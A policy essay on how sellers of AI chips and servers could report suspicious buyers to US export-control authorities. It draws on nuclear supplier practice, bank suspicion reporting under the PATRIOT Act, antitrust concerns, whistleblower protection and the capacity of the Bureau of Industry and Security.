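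Some makers of nuclear-related equipment, such as specialised vacuum pumps, report suspicious enquiries as well as orders. After the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network was exposed in 2004, the International Atomic Energy Agency began collecting such enquiries from companies that volunteered them, with their governments' agreement. An enquiry can show what a secret programme is missing even if no sale follows.

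Enquiries about AI chips would reveal much less, because thousands of honest companies want the same Nvidia servers. Few organisations have a legitimate use for equipment suited to uranium enrichment, so an unfamiliar buyer stands out. The nuclear programme's results are also mostly confidential, so it is hard to judge how well it works.

### Who should receive the reports

BIS is the natural recipient for reports about export controls, which it can compare with licence applications and shipping records. It already gets some information indirectly from banks. *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions*, by Abdelhady, notes that in November 2023 FinCEN and BIS announced a label for suspicion reports about evasion of US export controls. A bank could use the label when reporting a new company that receives $50 million from an unrelated Chinese firm and sends the money to a server builder the next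 day. The server builder would see the prompt payment but not where the money came from.

A scheme to find undeclared developers would need another recipient for its reports, because BIS's job is to control exports, not to supervise domestic AI developers. Foreign sellers may also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send customer data to Washington. Financial regulators have dealt with this problem by having each bank report to its own government. Governments then exchange information through the Egmont Group, whose 182 members are national financial intelligence units. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN, the US unit, received 1,131 requests from foreign units and sent 1,115 responses. Foreign units also volunteered information 888 times. A chip network could start with far fewer members, such as the United States, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and the other main countries through which AI servers pass.

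### Stopping a refused buyer from trying the next seller

Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear technology, tell one another when they deny a licence for listed dual-use equipment. Other members should then consult the government that refused before they approve essentially the same sale. This works only if somebody has applied for a licence, but a chip seller with doubts will often drop the order before applying.

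Banks can warn one another directly. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects financial institutions from liability when they share information to identify possible money laundering or terrorism. To qualify, they must register with FinCEN, confirm that the other institution has registered too, and keep the information secure. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed platform for cloud providers would work similarly.

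According to FinCEN, more than 7,200 institutions had registered in fiscal 2025, and about 65,500 suspicion reports mentioned this sharing. That is only 1.4% of all suspicion reports, although the shared cases may be the more complicated ones. A voluntary scheme for chips would have a further weakness, because careful sellers would join but the resellers that smugglers prefer would not.

Section 314(a) of the same law, under which the government initiates the search, may be the better model. Investigators send FinCEN the names of people or companies they reasonably suspect, and financial institutions must search their records for those names. In fiscal 2025, investigators submitted 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 matches, or about nine per subject. BIS could similarly send large chip sellers and cloud providers the name of a refused buyer, with its owners, delivery site and bank account.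 If ten front companies had used the same warehouse, BIS could add up their purchases from the replies without any seller learning what the others had sold.

#### Antitrust law and protection for those who report

Having the government ask the questions also reduces the antitrust risk. If several server builders agreed not to supply a customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Sellers that share warnings directly should therefore exchange only facts relevant to diversion, leave out prices, and each decide alone whether to sell. Order sizes are commercially sensitive but needed to detect a purchase split among sellers, so BIS or an independent clearing house should add them up. Congress could also create an antitrust exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that exchange information about cyber threats.

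A customer can't successfully sue a US bank for reporting it to FinCEN. Chip sellers appear to have no protection this broad, so a customer might sue one for defamation or breach of a confidentiality clause. Congress would need to protect honest reports before making them compulsory.

Employees may need protection from their own managers, since prosecutors allege that Super Micro executives worked to lift holds that compliance staff had imposed. FinCEN has run a whistleblower programme since 2021 and evaluated 198 new tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. A similar programme for chip exports would let compliance officers report to the government when managers overrule them.

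#### Secrecy towards the customer

US law forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported. Chip sellers could also keep their reports secret, but they can't hide the inquiry, because they have to question the customer to resolve a warning sign. The buyer also learns a lot from a refusal, though the seller can at least avoid explaining which answer led to it.

Most flagged orders are innocent, and a warning shared secretly among sellers could leave a legitimate startup unable to buy chips anywhere without knowing why. Sellers should share a warning only if the customer has failed to resolve the flag, and the warning should expire after about a year unless new evidence appears. A customer that several sellers have turned away should be able to ask BIS for a review, even if BIS won't say who reported it.

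### What BIS could handle

BIS would struggle to handle a large number of reports. As of July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, but they think even that wouldn't fully close the gap.

Following up suspicion reports would be much harder than reading them. If sellers filed 2,000 reports a year and each took a day to review, BIS would need about nine people to review them. If half of the reports required a visit, those 1,000 visits would equal two-thirds of the end-use checks that BIS now makes each year for all products. BIS would need more inspectors, or the accredited auditors that Aarne and Grunewald propose.

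For threshold reports, a good database matters more than having people to read them. Avellar and Grunewald would have companies upload documents to a single BIS platform, and expect large language models to do much of the review. The form should be short. GAO found that investigators often use the account numbers and locations in banks' cash reports, but an estimated 75% of agencies rarely or never use the industry codes. A chip report could list only the buyer, its owners, the delivery site, the product, the quantity and the serial numbers.

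If Congress grants the authority and protects sellers, BIS could begin with two narrow reporting duties. Designers, server builders and distributors would file an automatic report when a customer's 12-month total passed a threshold that BIS revises every year. All sellers would also have to report any large order they refused because of an unresolved flag, or the customer withdrew under questioning. An auditor can look for refusals and withdrawals in a seller's records, so sellers would find it harder to avoid reporting than under a duty based on suspicion alone, and would have less reason to report defensively. A seller could avoid this second duty by never questioning customers, but ignoring red flags already exposes sellers to liability.
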